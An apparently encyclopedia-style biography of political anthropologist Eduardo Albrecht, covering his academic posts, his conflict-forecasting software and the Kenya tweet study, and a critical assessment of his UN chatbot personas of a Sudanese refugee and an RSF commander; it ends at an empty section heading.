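# Eduardo Albrecht: academic career and work on AI in government

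## Education, university posts and current roles

Eduardo Albrecht is a political anthropologist who studies how governments and international organisations use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people. His main job is at Mercy University in New York, where the current faculty profile, *Eduardo Zachary Albrecht*, lists him as a professor and director of the International Relations and Diplomacy programme. He also teaches part-time as an adjunct at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) and at City College, part of the City University of New York (CUNY).

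Outside his university work, Albrecht is chief executive and co-founder of Dublr.ai, according to Carnegie Council's *Eduardo Albrecht*, a speaker page that links to a panel discussion from April 2026. He was also a senior fellow at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), but United Nations University's *Eduardo Albrecht* now lists him under "Former Personnel".

Political anthropology is the study of power and government through close observation of how people live with them. A political scientist might compare constitutions or voting records, but a political anthropologist is more likely to spend months among people who have to deal with a police force or a benefits office, watching what they do. The field is broad enough that one handbook, *A Companion to the Anthropology of Politics*, has chapters on sovereignty, militarization, human rights, mafias, popular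 justice and "genetic citizenship".

The field's characteristic method is ethnography, in which a researcher studies a group through long contact, observation and interviews. Pardo (2023), an anthropologist who has worked in London, Naples and rural Burgundy, describes fieldwork as a "holistic study of the chosen setting". Pardo changes methods from place to place but keeps the same underlying framework. The work is slow, and one researcher can get to know only a limited number of people. In much of his later research, Albrecht tries to get around that limit with software.

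UNU-CPR is a think tank within the United Nations University, a UN network of research institutes with headquarters in Tokyo. The centre's researchers write reports and briefs for UN officials and member states on conflict prevention and other subjects. A fellowship there is a policy research post rather than a diplomatic post or a university professorship.

### Degrees

Most of the dates in Albrecht's career come from a CV he wrote in late 2023. Several institutions have also published biographies of him, but these are not all independent sources. The Mercy and Columbia profiles, for example, share whole paragraphs almost word for word, so they presumably draw on one text, which he probably supplied. The institutions' own records, which include contact lists, a course catalogue and the announcement of a promotion, are stronger evidence. The table combines the CV with those records.

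| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | BA, International Affairs and History | John Cabot University, Rome |
| 2000 (or 2001) | MA, Anthropology of Development | SOAS, University of London |
| 2009–2015 | Assistant professor | Pukyong National University, Busan |
| 2010 | PhD in anthropology | SOAS, University of London |
| 2015–present | Faculty member, full professor since 2025 | Mercy University, New York |
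| 2016–present | Director, International Relations and Diplomacy | Mercy University, New York |
| 2018 to some point in 2024–2026 | Associate dean | Mercy University, New York |
| 2022–present | Adjunct | City College, CUNY |
| 2023–present | Adjunct | Columbia University, SIPA |

The first degree is the best documented of the three. John Cabot University, an American university in Rome, interviewed Albrecht about his 2025 book, and the interview, *Political Automation*, gives the same year and subjects for the degree as his CV.

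He then moved to London to study at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), a college of the University of London that specialises in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In his CV he dates his master's degree to 2000, but an older version of Mercy University's *Eduardo Zachary Albrecht* gives the year as 2001. The CV is probably the better source, since it is his own account and names the subject of the degree. But both years could be right, because a one-year master's that began in autumn 1999 would have finished around September 2000, and British universities often confer degrees some months after students finish the work.

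Albrecht's CV and university profiles date his doctorate to 2010, but sources differ on its field. The CV gives "Political Anthropology". Four other biographies give Social Anthropology: the author's note to his first book, *Alter-globalization in Southern Europe* (2017), and short notes from International Policy Digest, the International Growth Centre and Technopolitics, the website of the Global Techno-Politics Forum. The older Mercy profile gives only the department, Anthropology and Sociology.

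Social anthropology is the usual British name for the whole discipline, and political anthropology is one branch of it. Most likely, "social" was the formal name of the degree and "political" describes what he worked on.

Only SOAS's record of the degree could settle the point, because the biographies probably all rely on what Albrecht told their publishers at the time.

Albrecht's CV lists no posts for most of the roughly ten years between the master's degree and the doctorate. It does list a few public talks in Italy, on African immigrants in the south of the country (Rome, 2006), human rights in Tibet (Rome, 2007) and labour rights for unemployed young people (Naples, 2008).

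### Busan, 2009–2015

A year before he finished his PhD, Albrecht took his first listed university post, in the Division of International Studies at Pukyong National University, a public university in Busan, South Korea. He worked there until 2015, teaching international relations, EU-Asia relations and regional integration, the study of how neighbouring states build common institutions. He also chaired examination committees for master's and doctoral students and founded the university's debate club in 2014. From 2010 to 2014 he had a grant of about $9,000 a year from the Korean Research Foundation. During these years he did research with North Korean defectors and started his first forecasting project.

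The biographies directly contradict each other only on his rank at Pukyong. His CV lists him as an assistant professor for all six years. The International Policy Digest note, which dates from his time in Busan, gives the same rank. The International Growth Centre and Technopolitics notes, both from after he left, describe him as a former associate professor, as does Columbia SIPA's *Eduardo Albrecht*.

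Assistant professor is much more likely to be the correct rank. The International Policy Digest note mentions Ethnographic Edge, the forecasting project Albrecht founded in 2013, so the note dates from that year or later. That leaves at most two years for a promotion.

His CV entry for Mercy also suggests that he was not promoted to associate professor at Pukyong. The CV lists him as "Associate Professor (Tenured)" at Mercy from 2015 onwards, but the author's note to his 2017 book still gives his rank there as assistant professor. If the note is right, he listed the highest rank he had reached at Mercy for the whole period. If he listed Pukyong the same way, a late promotion to associate professor there would appear in the CV, and it doesn't.

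### Mercy, from 2015

Albrecht gave a talk on US foreign policy in Asia at Mercy College in March 2011 and joined the faculty in 2015. Older biographies use that name for what is now Mercy University. The university dates the change to August 22, 2023. *Charter Applications* (Morton-Bentley, 2023) had presented the same date that June to the New York State Board of Regents, which charters colleges in the state.

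Albrecht has directed Mercy University's International Relations and Diplomacy programme since 2016, and the university's catalogue entry, *International Relations and Diplomacy, B.S.*, still lists him as director. Half of the bachelor's degree's 120 credits are for general education, 27 are for required courses in the major, and the rest are for languages and electives. Students can take internships with international organisations and compete in Model UN, where they act as national delegations. As of late 2023, Albrecht taught the capstone (final project) course and a course on international negotiation and diplomacy.

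Mercy promoted him to full professor in 2025. The university announced the promotion in a report on a faculty ceremony held on "Monday, May 19", but didn't give the year. The report uses the name Mercy University, so the ceremony took place after August 2023, and since then May 19 has fallen on a Monday only in 2025.

Albrecht became associate dean of the School of Social and Behavioral Sciences in 2018, but he almost certainly no longer holds the post. An older copy of Mercy University's *School of Social & Behavioral Sciences* page, whose latest dated news item is from March 2024, lists him and Wendi Vescio as the two associate deans. The current version, which carries news from September 2026, lists Sarah Hahn as the only associate dean and leaves Albrecht off the contact list. It also shows an interim dean in place of Stuart Sidle, who had announced Albrecht's promotion. Albrecht's current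 profile gives him no dean's title.

Mercy University still calls him associate dean on one programme page, but it also calls him associate professor there, which he stopped being in 2025, so the page is out of date. He therefore left the deanship at some point between spring 2024 and September 2026.

Albrecht lists the William F. Olson Chair in Civic and Cultural Studies at Mercy for 2021, with a value of $5,000. The chair is a faculty award, not a permanent professorship, and Mercy gave it to a historian, Soonyi Lee, at its 2025 ceremony.

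### Adjunct teaching and shorter affiliations

Albrecht has taught a graduate course in international political economy as an adjunct at City College's Colin Powell School for Civic and Global Leadership since 2022. In 2023 he also became an adjunct at Columbia, starting with a graduate course called "AI and Conflict Prevention", the course closest to his research. His CV lists him as an adjunct associate professor at Columbia, but Columbia SIPA now lists him as an adjunct professor. The most likely explanation is that Columbia raised his title after Mercy did.

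During his years in Busan, Albrecht held two visiting fellowships, both concerning North Korea. In 2011, at the European Institute for Asian Studies, a research institute in Brussels, he worked on the country's relations with the EU. In 2012, at the International Peace Institute, a think tank in New York, he tested an AI-based method for quantifying its relations with the UN Security Council. Each fellowship led to a short policy paper, the first in 2012 and the second in 2013. Several of his biographies, including the Mercy and Columbia profiles, mention the fellowships, but the dates and topics come only from Albrecht himself.

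He returned to John Cabot University in the summer of 2022 to teach a course on the anthropology of global politics. He has been US coordinator and adviser for its Guarini Institute for Public Affairs since 2018, and the university described that collaboration as ongoing in 2025.

Albrecht's other affiliations are more minor. The Global Techno-Politics Forum made him an associate fellow in 2021, and Technopolitics lists him under "Democracy". He took part in the Carnegie Council's New Leaders programme from 2016 to 2018, long before the council featured him as a speaker. In 2023 he also became a senior researcher in the office of the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, where he says he supported the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

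## From fieldwork to software that forecasts unrest

Albrecht ran a civil rights organisation in Italy for part of the decade before his doctorate, a period that is otherwise undocumented. According to *Big Data in Politics*, a John Cabot University alumni interview from around 2019, he worked for nonprofits in Italy for six years and founded Rising South, which he directed until 2008. The organisation worked on migration, the environment and civil rights, and raised a million euros a year in donations.

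Albrecht leaves Rising South out of his CV, and no outside source confirms the donations figure. But the work would fit the talks he gave in Italy in those years on immigrants, Tibet and unemployed young people.

### Fieldwork in Italy and South Korea

Albrecht's doctoral thesis was probably about activists in Naples. None of his biographies gives its title, but in 2011, a year after he got the degree, he published a 35-page article on the anti-globalisation movement in the city. His other fieldwork articles from that year are about South Korea, where he had only started working in 2009.

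The Naples research grew into his first book, *Alter-globalization in Southern Europe* (2017), for which he also interviewed activists in Athens and Barcelona. Many in the movement prefer the name "alter-globalisation" because they want a different kind of globalisation rather than none.

Albrecht argues in the book that the movement is "anti-political", meaning that its members want social change but don't seek office. He explains this with liminality, the anthropologists' term for the middle stage of a ritual, when a person has left one status and not yet entered another. He says the movement holds young middle-class people in such a stage, between a shrinking state and a growing informal economy, where they can act like revolutionaries without giving up their privileges.

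Benjamin Law, who reviewed the book for the LSE Review of Books, found it vivid but thought Albrecht had neglected class. Albrecht describes the activists as averse to any fixed class identity and treats the other groups they talk about as "lifestyles". But his own fieldwork supports Law's objection. At a dinner party Albrecht attended in an upper-class part of Naples, people called the poorer districts ugly and the richer ones pretty.

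Law also disliked the book's conclusion that a stereotype only has to make sense to the activist who uses it. He wrote that nobody could refute the alt-right's stereotypes by that standard either.

In South Korea, Albrecht studied cosmetic surgery. In *Embodying Progress* (2016), he asked how the country's rapid growth since the early 1960s had affected the way people see and use their bodies. (His CV dates the article to 2015, but the British Library's record puts it in the March 2016 issue.) He used a phenomenological method, which relies on people's descriptions of their own experience, to study young Koreans who had some experience of surgery.

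He examined two hypotheses. The first was that South Korea's transformation depended partly on an "ideology of progress" that values economic productivity above other parts of life. The second was that this ideology shows in how people manage their bodies, using surgery to make them more "productive". Personal accounts are good evidence for the second hypothesis but much weaker evidence for the first, which is about what drove a whole economy.

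Albrecht also did fieldwork with North Korean defectors in Seoul and in 2011 published an article on their experiences of "state, family and body". His other articles from the Busan years are mostly reviews of policy and political thought, on subjects such as Italian labour law, corruption in Myanmar and the dispute between China and Japan over the Senkaku Islands.

### Why he turned to AI

The first AI project in Albrecht's CV is his 2012 work on North Korea and the UN Security Council. The resulting paper's subtitle, "Action, Reaction, Trust, and Mistrust", suggests that he was tracking how each side responded to the other. Foreign researchers can hardly do fieldwork inside North Korea, which may be one reason he tried software.

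His own explanation is more political. When John Cabot University asked what had surprised him in his fieldwork, he answered that "revolution is not what it used to be". He said states now had so much control, partly because of communication technology, that revolution had become "something of an entertaining pastime". He credited the idea to Guy Debord, the French theorist who wrote *Society of the Spectacle* (1967), and said this had prompted him to study social media, machine learning and AI.

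The explanation fits the 2017 book, whose activists avoid competing for power. But he gave it about seven years after his first AI project, and an earlier paper points to a more practical motive. In *The posthuman anthropologist*, a paper for a 2014 conference in Tallinn, Albrecht asked how an anthropologist could deal with "millions of informants simultaneously". Marketers, financiers and doctors were already using AI to find patterns in online data. Many anthropologists held back because the data lacked the intimacy of fieldwork, but Albrecht thought the discipline could not avoid the technology.

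He proposed that anthropologists build their own theories into the software's models and keep checking the results against local knowledge, an approach he later named "prosthetic ethnography". In his Mercy University profile, he argues that fieldwork and algorithms can correct each other and that together they can predict and explain unrest.

He described the method to John Cabot University in enough detail to set it out in steps:

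1. Collect what people write in several "online milieus", such as social media, messaging services, specialist blogs and the comments under news articles.
2. Score the text as positive or negative with natural language processing (software that analyses human language).
3. Use machine learning to find patterns in past online behaviour that recurred around real political events, such as anti-government protests.
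4. Watch for the same patterns in new data, and issue a forecast as a percentage chance within a set period.
5. Interview people, on site or online, and use what they say to recalibrate the software.

The last step separates the method from ordinary data analysis. In his published forecasting work, though, people usually played a smaller part than this.

At the time of the interview, he was writing a book about forecasting political crises in this way, but his late-2023 CV lists no such book.

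### Ethnographic Edge, 2013–2018

Ethnographic Edge, the forecasting project Albrecht started during his years in Busan, was based in London and used software from Recorded Future, a company that collects and analyses online information. Recorded Future's *Predicting Recurring Patterns in Geopolitical Crises* describes how the project worked. The software scanned news sites and blogs and measured their sentiment. Ethnographic Edge's own algorithms then compared the results with past patterns, and a match produced a signal that tensions would rise or fall. Researchers checked each signal against its social and cultural context, dropped those that didn't fit, and published a report on the rest.

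In late November 2013, just as Iran reached an interim nuclear agreement with six world powers, the software indicated that regional tensions would rise over the next two weeks. Most governments welcomed the agreement, but the researchers attributed the expected rise to Israeli and Saudi anger at the deal. They also expected oil prices to dip and then climb. According to Recorded Future, both forecasts came true.

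A forecast about Turkey is less impressive. According to International Policy Digest's *Ethnographic Edge's Crystal Ball*, the project registered a 13-day negative signal on June 3rd, 2013, and predicted that the protests around Istanbul's Taksim Square would continue and hurt Turkish stocks. The protests had begun several days earlier. The signal also concerned the amount of media coverage, which is easier to predict from media data than events on the street are.

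Both articles credit Ethnographic Edge with 80% accuracy, but that figure deserves little weight. Neither article gives the number of forecasts or the rule for counting one as correct, and a coin toss would get about half of such up-or-down forecasts right. The researchers also discarded signals they found implausible, so the 80% may cover only the remaining forecasts. The sources are not independent either, since Recorded Future supplied the software and Albrecht has an author page at International Policy Digest.

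In 2016 the project joined with Global Risk Insights, a political risk publication, to produce forecasts for investors. The publication promised that its *Future Generator* would predict "media sentiment towards a country's political environment" about a month ahead, on the theory that news coverage moves markets. Local analysts supplied the context. One forecast was that news about Malawi would turn negative by mid-May because of drought and "infringements on democracy".

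### The Kenya study

Albrecht's most detailed published test of forecasting appeared in February 2019 from the International Growth Centre, a research centre on economic development. In *The relationship between influential actors' language and violence*, Mahony, Albrecht and Sensoy (2019) examined whether the tone of Kenyan leaders' tweets could predict deaths from political violence rather than headlines.

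The researchers consulted 24 experts on Kenya and picked the 30 people the experts most often named as influential. They then collected 6,100 of these people's tweets from 2012 to 2017. Commercial software scored the tweets for positive, negative and violent language using a "bag-of-words" method, which relies on lists of words and ignores word order. The researchers measured actual violence by the daily deaths recorded by the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED). Because these counts came from an outside source, the researchers could not define violence to suit their hypothesis.

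They trained a random forest on the data from 2012 to 2015. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. The model used 30 days of scores to predict whether average deaths over a coming period would be more than 25% above the overall average. They then tested it on data from 2016 and 2017.

The model's accuracy came close to 85% when it forecast 100 to 125 days ahead. Accuracy was poor at five or ten days and fell sharply again beyond about 150 days. At those ranges, the model mostly made the same prediction. The researchers suggested that leaders' language might affect violence only after a delay.

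The 85% figure is less solid than it looks, for several reasons:

- **Few separate outcomes.** Two years contain only about seven separate 100-day periods, so most of the test cases must have overlapped. Kenya also held just one general election in the training years and one in the test years, which makes it hard to tell the effect of leaders' language from that of the election calendar.
- **Choice of period.** The researchers tried many look-ahead periods on the same test data, and the headline figure comes from the best of them.
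- **Other inputs.** The data included ACLED's daily counts of riots and attacks as well as the tweets. The researchers had not yet measured how much each input contributed, so the tweets may have added little to what recent violence already showed.
- **Few tweets.** The 30 people together account for fewer than three tweets a day, so on most days the model had nothing from most of them.

The researchers called the study a pilot and claimed only an association, not a cause. They warned that the software could miss sarcasm and coded language and handled Kenya's smaller languages poorly. Their list of influential people left out many local figures who could mobilise a crowd, and they had no record of the small meetings that are important in Kenyan politics. According to a synopsis on ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, they tested the group's language as a whole,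 not any one person's.

The study is also only a partial test of prosthetic ethnography. The experts used local knowledge to choose whose tweets to follow, but the researchers did not report any interviews afterwards to recalibrate the model.

Newer systems use far more data, but their forecasts are still often wrong. *AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, 2026) reports 63–76% accuracy for a World Bank model of conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested on data not used to train it. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Kenyan ones, because the models predict different things. Other systems now estimate the number of deaths instead of a rise or fall. VIEWS, developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, does this every month for up to three years ahead.

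### Peloria and Structured Data Analytics

In 2019, Albrecht presented the Kenya findings at the OECD and spoke at DARPA, the US military's research agency, about forecasting political violence. DARPA was an obvious audience because forecasting is "a longstanding tradition" in US intelligence and defence, according to Roff's *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* (2020).

By then he was turning the research into a business. He lists himself as co-founder of Peloria, a political risk consultancy, from 2019 to 2022, and as founder of Structured Data Analytics from 2020 to 2021.

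There are two accounts of how Peloria began. Albrecht told John Cabot University that Ethnographic Edge had "recently evolved into" Peloria, and said the name is a botanical term for unusual regularity in flowers that are normally irregular. Peloria's *Who we are* explains the name in much the same way but traces the firm to Chris Mahony, its chief executive, and Rohini Srihari, its chief data scientist. It credits the Kenya study to Mahony alone and leaves out Albrecht.

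The published version of the study lists Albrecht as the second of three authors and gives the name of the app that organised the data as Ethnographic Edge. His role in founding the company is less certain, but he probably had one. He was already describing Peloria as his project around 2019, and the company might well have removed him from its website after he left in 2022.

Albrecht claims wider use of his software in his Columbia SIPA CV. He writes that he led research at Peloria for the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office on conflict prediction software "deployed in Kenya, Ukraine". He also lists a World Bank project, through Structured Data Analytics, with software deployed in the DRC, Somalia and Ethiopia.

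The World Bank claim has some outside support. The World Bank article *How AI and machine learning can predict and explain social risks* describes one model for three eastern provinces of the DRC and another for the borderlands of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. Peloria says it developed these models with the bank. The places match Albrecht's list, but the article doesn't mention him or Structured Data Analytics. Peloria also published the models in 2026, four years after his project ended.

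"Deployed" may also be too strong, because the bank calls the models proofs of concept, though it says they already inform its projects. The Horn of Africa model uses satellite images of buildings in 56 towns and cities to predict changes in population, so it is not conflict prediction software in the usual sense.

There is no outside confirmation for Kenya or Ukraine. Peloria mentions work with unnamed G7 governments and a project on conflict in "Eurasia". This would be consistent with a British contract about Ukraine but doesn't prove there was one. The FCDO did pay for this kind of research. The Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict* describes a forecasting model built with FCDO money by a different team, the economists Hannes Mueller, Christopher Rauh and Alessandro Ruggieri.

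## Research for the UN University and the AI refugee persona

In 2022, the year he left Peloria, Albrecht became a senior fellow at UNU-CPR. He still worked on AI and conflict, but now advised the UN on such systems instead of selling them. He says he began his research for the Secretary-General's AI advisory body in 2023.

*The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees*, a July 2025 article from People of Color in Tech, still calls him a senior fellow. He had probably left the centre by April 2026, when Carnegie Council introduced him at a panel as a professor and company founder and didn't mention the fellowship.

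### Studies of forecasting and disinformation

In *Predictive technologies in conflict prevention* (2023), Albrecht considered how the UN could use the kind of software he had worked on for a decade. His central recommendation was the precautionary principle, under which a technology that could do serious harm is held back until there is good reason to think it safe. He wanted member states to work with policy researchers and people who run peace operations in the field on a common process for applying it. The report is dated June 2023, but UNU's website gives January 2024, so citations differ on the year.

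The UN was already interested in such software. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, cites Albrecht's report in its *Radar Spotlight* article, which also describes a Security Council meeting in July 2023. The Swiss ambassador, Pascale Baeriswyl, told the council about a prototype that the Swiss university ETH was developing with the UN's crisis centre to see whether AI analysis could help protect civilians and peacekeepers.

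Albrecht's other studies for the centre were about false information. They were part of a joint project with Interpeace, a peacebuilding organisation, on AI and political violence in Ivory Coast, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Governments and UN bodies were drafting AI rules that generally paid too little attention to political violence, and UNU-CPR wanted to fill that gap.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Disinformation and Conflict*, Fournier-Tombs, Brubaker and Albrecht (2023) argued that disinformation had become more aggressive since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They thought generative AI could spread falsehoods faster, and even to people without internet access. They recommended more money for fact-checking, digital literacy programmes, more effort from social media companies, and coordination between national, regional and global schemes to govern AI. Most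 of these measures would work just as well against falsehoods written by people.

The evidence on AI was still limited. The project's report on the region, Interpeace's *Disinformation and Peacebuilding in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2024), says only that advances in generative AI have "begun to be linked" to disinformation campaigns and hate speech. The best-known case the project cites, Facebook's role in spreading hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, predates generative AI. It is good evidence that social media can feed violence, but not that AI makes the problem worse.

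### How Ask Amina and Ask Abdalla work

Albrecht's best-known work for the centre is about AI personas, chatbots that answer as a member of a particular group might. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two of them, each with a video avatar.

Ask Amina plays a middle-aged woman in Metche, an overcrowded camp in eastern Chad where most of the refugees are Masalit people from Darfur, in western Sudan. Ask Abdalla plays a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of them fled. Abdalla's unit operates around El Geneina, which is also the home town Amina gives in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a press report from July 2025. (The working paper puts Abdalla in eastern Sudan, but El Geneina is in the far west, close to Chad.)

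Albrecht wanted aid workers to ask Amina about needs in the camp, and negotiators to practise with Abdalla. He argued that aid projects often fail because outsiders misjudge what people want. Ordinary surveys, he said, take time and often rely on untrained interpreters, and people may give misleading answers to someone who controls their food supply. Interviews were also dangerous during the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016.

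Both personas use an OpenAI language model through HeyGen, a company that makes video avatars. People of Color in Tech identifies the model as GPT-4o mini. By itself, a language model answers from patterns in its training text, which probably contains little by or about people in Metche. Albrecht therefore added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, along with the question and a short description of the persona. The model writes an answer in character, and the avatar speaks it.

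RAG can only search what is already in the store. Albrecht's main idea was to have the store filled by an "anthropologist agent", a program that chooses what to look for. The agent was meant to find existing research on a group, collect things the group has produced, organise the material by a clear code of research ethics, and keep it up to date. For the pilot, Albrecht used agent software from the company Novapersonas. The store for each persona held several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and about as many cultural items, such as folklore, religious texts, local news and posts from diaspora forums.

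It isn't clear how much of this the agent did alone. Albrecht thanks three students for helping with the "agent knowledge base and avatar creation", and he describes the pilot as far from a fully developed system.

The design also leaves out the interviews that were central to prosthetic ethnography. Software did the fieldwork for Amina, and Albrecht doesn't report talking to anyone in Metche.

### The 80% test

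Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions based on four documents that were not in its store. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80%.

Two of the documents, a nutrition survey and a report on food aid, came from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme in 2021. The others were a 2024 UNHCR report on people who had just crossed the border and a January 2025 news item from the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation.

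| Document | Questions | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nutrition survey, 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| Food aid report, 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| UNHCR report on new arrivals, 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Norwegian Refugee Council news item, 2025 | 8 | 8 |

Albrecht gives no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether 80% is good, but the questions and answers in his appendix provide a crude one. Twelve were yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer was yes for ten of them. A program that always answered yes would have got those ten right. Amina, which never answered no, got eight right.

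A better baseline, which Albrecht doesn't report trying, would be the same language model without the documents. If GPT-4o mini also got 16 with only a one-line description of Amina, the anthropologist agent would have added nothing to the score.

Amina got all eight of the other questions right, but Albrecht marked generously. Amina named three dangers when asked which of four it had met on the journey, and he still counted that as correct. He also treated lack of education as the correct answer to a question about the biggest challenge for children in the camp. The only evidence he gives is that 83% of children had no access to school, which doesn't show that schooling was a bigger problem than food or medical care. Some questions also overlap, so Amina scored twice for knowing that most of the refugees are women and children, and twice for saying that its family depended on food aid.

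In both answers about women and children, Amina gave the figure as "nearly 90 per cent". This statistic comes from an aid report, and few refugees would know it from experience. The model most likely got it from another document in the store or from its training data. Albrecht acknowledges in the paper that he couldn't rule out the training data as the source, because AI companies don't fully disclose it. But about two weeks later, Albrecht (2025) wrote in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, a post on UNU's website, that the questions were "not included in her training data".

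Amina could not answer whether it had anaemia or a measles vaccination. It answered that it had gone to school, although 77% of the women in the food aid report had not. It also answered that its children had attended school in Sudan before they fled, although 54% of households said theirs had not. Both answers describe more schooling than most of the refugees Amina represents had, which is a plausible mistake for a model trained largely on the writing of educated people.

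Some of the mistakes may be due to the test, though. Amina told 404 Media that it fled Sudan in June 2023, but three of the four wrong answers involve two documents from 2021, which describe refugees who were in Chad before it arrived. For example, a woman who had recently fled a war might well have no vaccination records.

Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that Amina may answer differently if someone repeats a question. He recommends larger samples and better measures of accuracy. Even if the 20 questions were a random sample of what aid workers might ask, a score of 80% would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 58% and 92%.

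Even a perfect score would leave out much of what an aid agency needs to know. In the documents, 58% of refugees had borrowed money and 96% of households had school-aged children, but Amina answered yes to both questions. An agency planning a budget needs to know the difference between 58% and 96%, which one persona can't show. That would take many personas whose answers varied as real people's do.

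The research Albrecht cites is divided on whether language models can simulate people's answers. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found that, with careful prompting, models could mirror the political attitudes of particular demographic groups. Sanders and colleagues (2023) found strong correlations between AI answers and real surveys in the US. But Boelaert and colleagues (2024) found that the models' answers varied too little and matched specific social groups poorly, a pattern they called "machine bias". Anthis and colleagues (2025) thought simulations were already good enough for exploratory work such as pilot studies.

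The American results probably don't carry over to Metche. Americans answer many surveys and write a lot online, so a model has far more to learn from. Albrecht warns that language models struggle with groups that rarely appear in their training data.

### The conversations with Abdalla

Albrecht ran one short negotiation about getting aid convoys to the city of El Fasher, with five messages from the negotiator and five replies from Abdalla. Abdalla asked for the convoys' routes and timing, insisted on military escorts and was reluctant to allow UN monitors, but it accepted a joint monitoring scheme with community representatives. Albrecht judged this mix of resistance and cooperation typical of armed groups. He didn't measure Abdalla's accuracy or compare the exchange with a real negotiation.

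Much of the conversation reads as if an aid official had written both parts. Abdalla says it is committed to protecting civilians and calls for "a balanced solution", although Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of crimes against humanity. When 404 Media's reporter asked about genocide, Abdalla described accusations that its own side had committed systematic killings and mass rapes. The answer was accurate, but few RSF commanders would give it. A negotiator who practised on Abdalla might expect real commanders to be much more reasonable than they are.

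Albrecht also had the two personas discuss what would make life better in the region. He found "surprising points of agreement" on education, regional stability and the safety of women and children. Both personas run on OpenAI's models, which tend to go along with whatever they are told, so they were more likely to agree than disagree.

### The case for personas and the five recommendations

Albrecht defends personas by comparing them with the alternatives available to aid agencies. He argues that a persona may be "better than no data at all" where fighting or disease makes surveys impossible. If agencies can conduct ordinary surveys, he wants personas only as a supplement, for example to help design a questionnaire or check answers that seem improbable.

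The Amina persona draws on earlier surveys and reports, including any errors their interviewers and interpreters made, so the alternative to using it is to read those documents. Software can help with that without playing a refugee. Albrecht mentions one example, the Humanitarian Data Insights Project, whose chat program lets aid workers ask questions about data from several sources.

Albrecht believes an agent can go beyond its sources and create new knowledge, as mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms. The comparison is weak because a theorem must be true if its axioms are, while a guess about what refugees want can be wrong even if every report it is based on is accurate.

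The paper ends with five recommendations:

1. A persona should be able to tell users which documents it used for an answer, and why someone originally collected that information.
2. It should explain how it got from the documents to the answer, in terms that a non-specialist can follow.
3. Agencies should begin with small pilots and add safeguards before they expand.
4. They should connect personas to the forecasting and planning tools they already have.
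5. The communities that personas portray should have the power to approve or change them.

Albrecht concedes that the first of these is limited, since users can trace what a persona takes from the document store but not what the model learned in training. He also found little openness among AI agent developers in general. Of the 67 systems in an index by Casper and colleagues (2025), only 19.4% had a disclosed formal safety policy.

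Albrecht's recommendation to connect personas to forecasting tools is the hardest to defend. His example is Project Jetson, which UNHCR used to forecast displacement in Somalia. He suggests asking personas of people who may soon have to flee where they would go. The personas' answers would come from existing information, though, so forecasters could easily mistake old evidence for new.

Albrecht says that refugee-led organisations from Darfur should review and approve Amina. He doesn't report that any had done so, yet he was already inviting readers to talk to Amina online. This is hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle he had recommended to the UN in 2023.

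### The workshop, the press and the students

UNU-CPR presented the personas at a workshop on May 15, 2025, six days before it published the paper. UNU's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists six speakers, including staff from the UN's peace operations department and its development programme, and notes that taking part did not imply endorsement. It doesn't list anyone from a refugee-led organisation.

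Albrecht reported that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others feared that the personas would reinforce biases or "sanitize or downplay real human suffering". But participants saw a use for the personas in training, where aid workers could examine their own assumptions before they met real refugees.

Albrecht shared some of these worries. Nine days before the workshop, he had written in *AI Agents in Global Governance* (2025) that taking part in decisions is a right in itself, not only a way to collect opinions. He warned that people who felt AI had replaced them might lose trust in international institutions, and he wanted communities to be able to opt out.

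The press began covering the project in July. According to People of Color in Tech, Matthew Gault of 404 Media found the personas' answers "generic and stilted", as if they came from UN reports rather than interviews with refugees. He was largely right about the sources, since reports by UN agencies and aid groups made up much of the document store.

Press accounts differ on who made the personas. A caption in 404 Media's report credits Amina to "a class at United Nations University". People of Color in Tech traces Abdalla to Albrecht's Columbia course on AI and conflict prevention. It says Albrecht and his students began designing the avatars after a class discussion.

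In the paper's acknowledgements, Albrecht thanks ten students, seven from Columbia, two from City College and one from Mercy. He also names Liselott Hitz, formerly of Doctors Without Borders, as research lead on the personas, and Matteo Bastioni, an art director, as the designer of the avatars. Most likely, the idea came out of the Columbia class and a larger team then developed it as a UNU-CPR project.

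Albrecht had answered the main criticism in his June post, a month before the press reports. He wrote that the research was "not proposing these technologies as ready solutions" and that he wanted to start a discussion about responsible use. He and Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led the centre's work on AI policy, gave 404 Media a similar explanation.

This fits the paper's call for small pilots, but other passages go further. Albrecht calls personas "a potential game changer" and says they can replace older methods in high-risk situations. He also suggests using Amina's answers to make a quick case to donors about whom to help first. These passages gave critics some reason to read the paper as a proposal.

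At the Carnegie Council panel in April 2026, Alexis Crews, a senior fellow at All Tech is Human, asked how AI replicas could represent communities whose languages the models don't cover. Albrecht replied that AI translation helps to include people who don't speak the majority language. But in his 2025 paper he had made an exception for local languages with too little text to train on. These probably include Masalit, which many people in Metche speak.

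## The book Political Automation and the company Dublr

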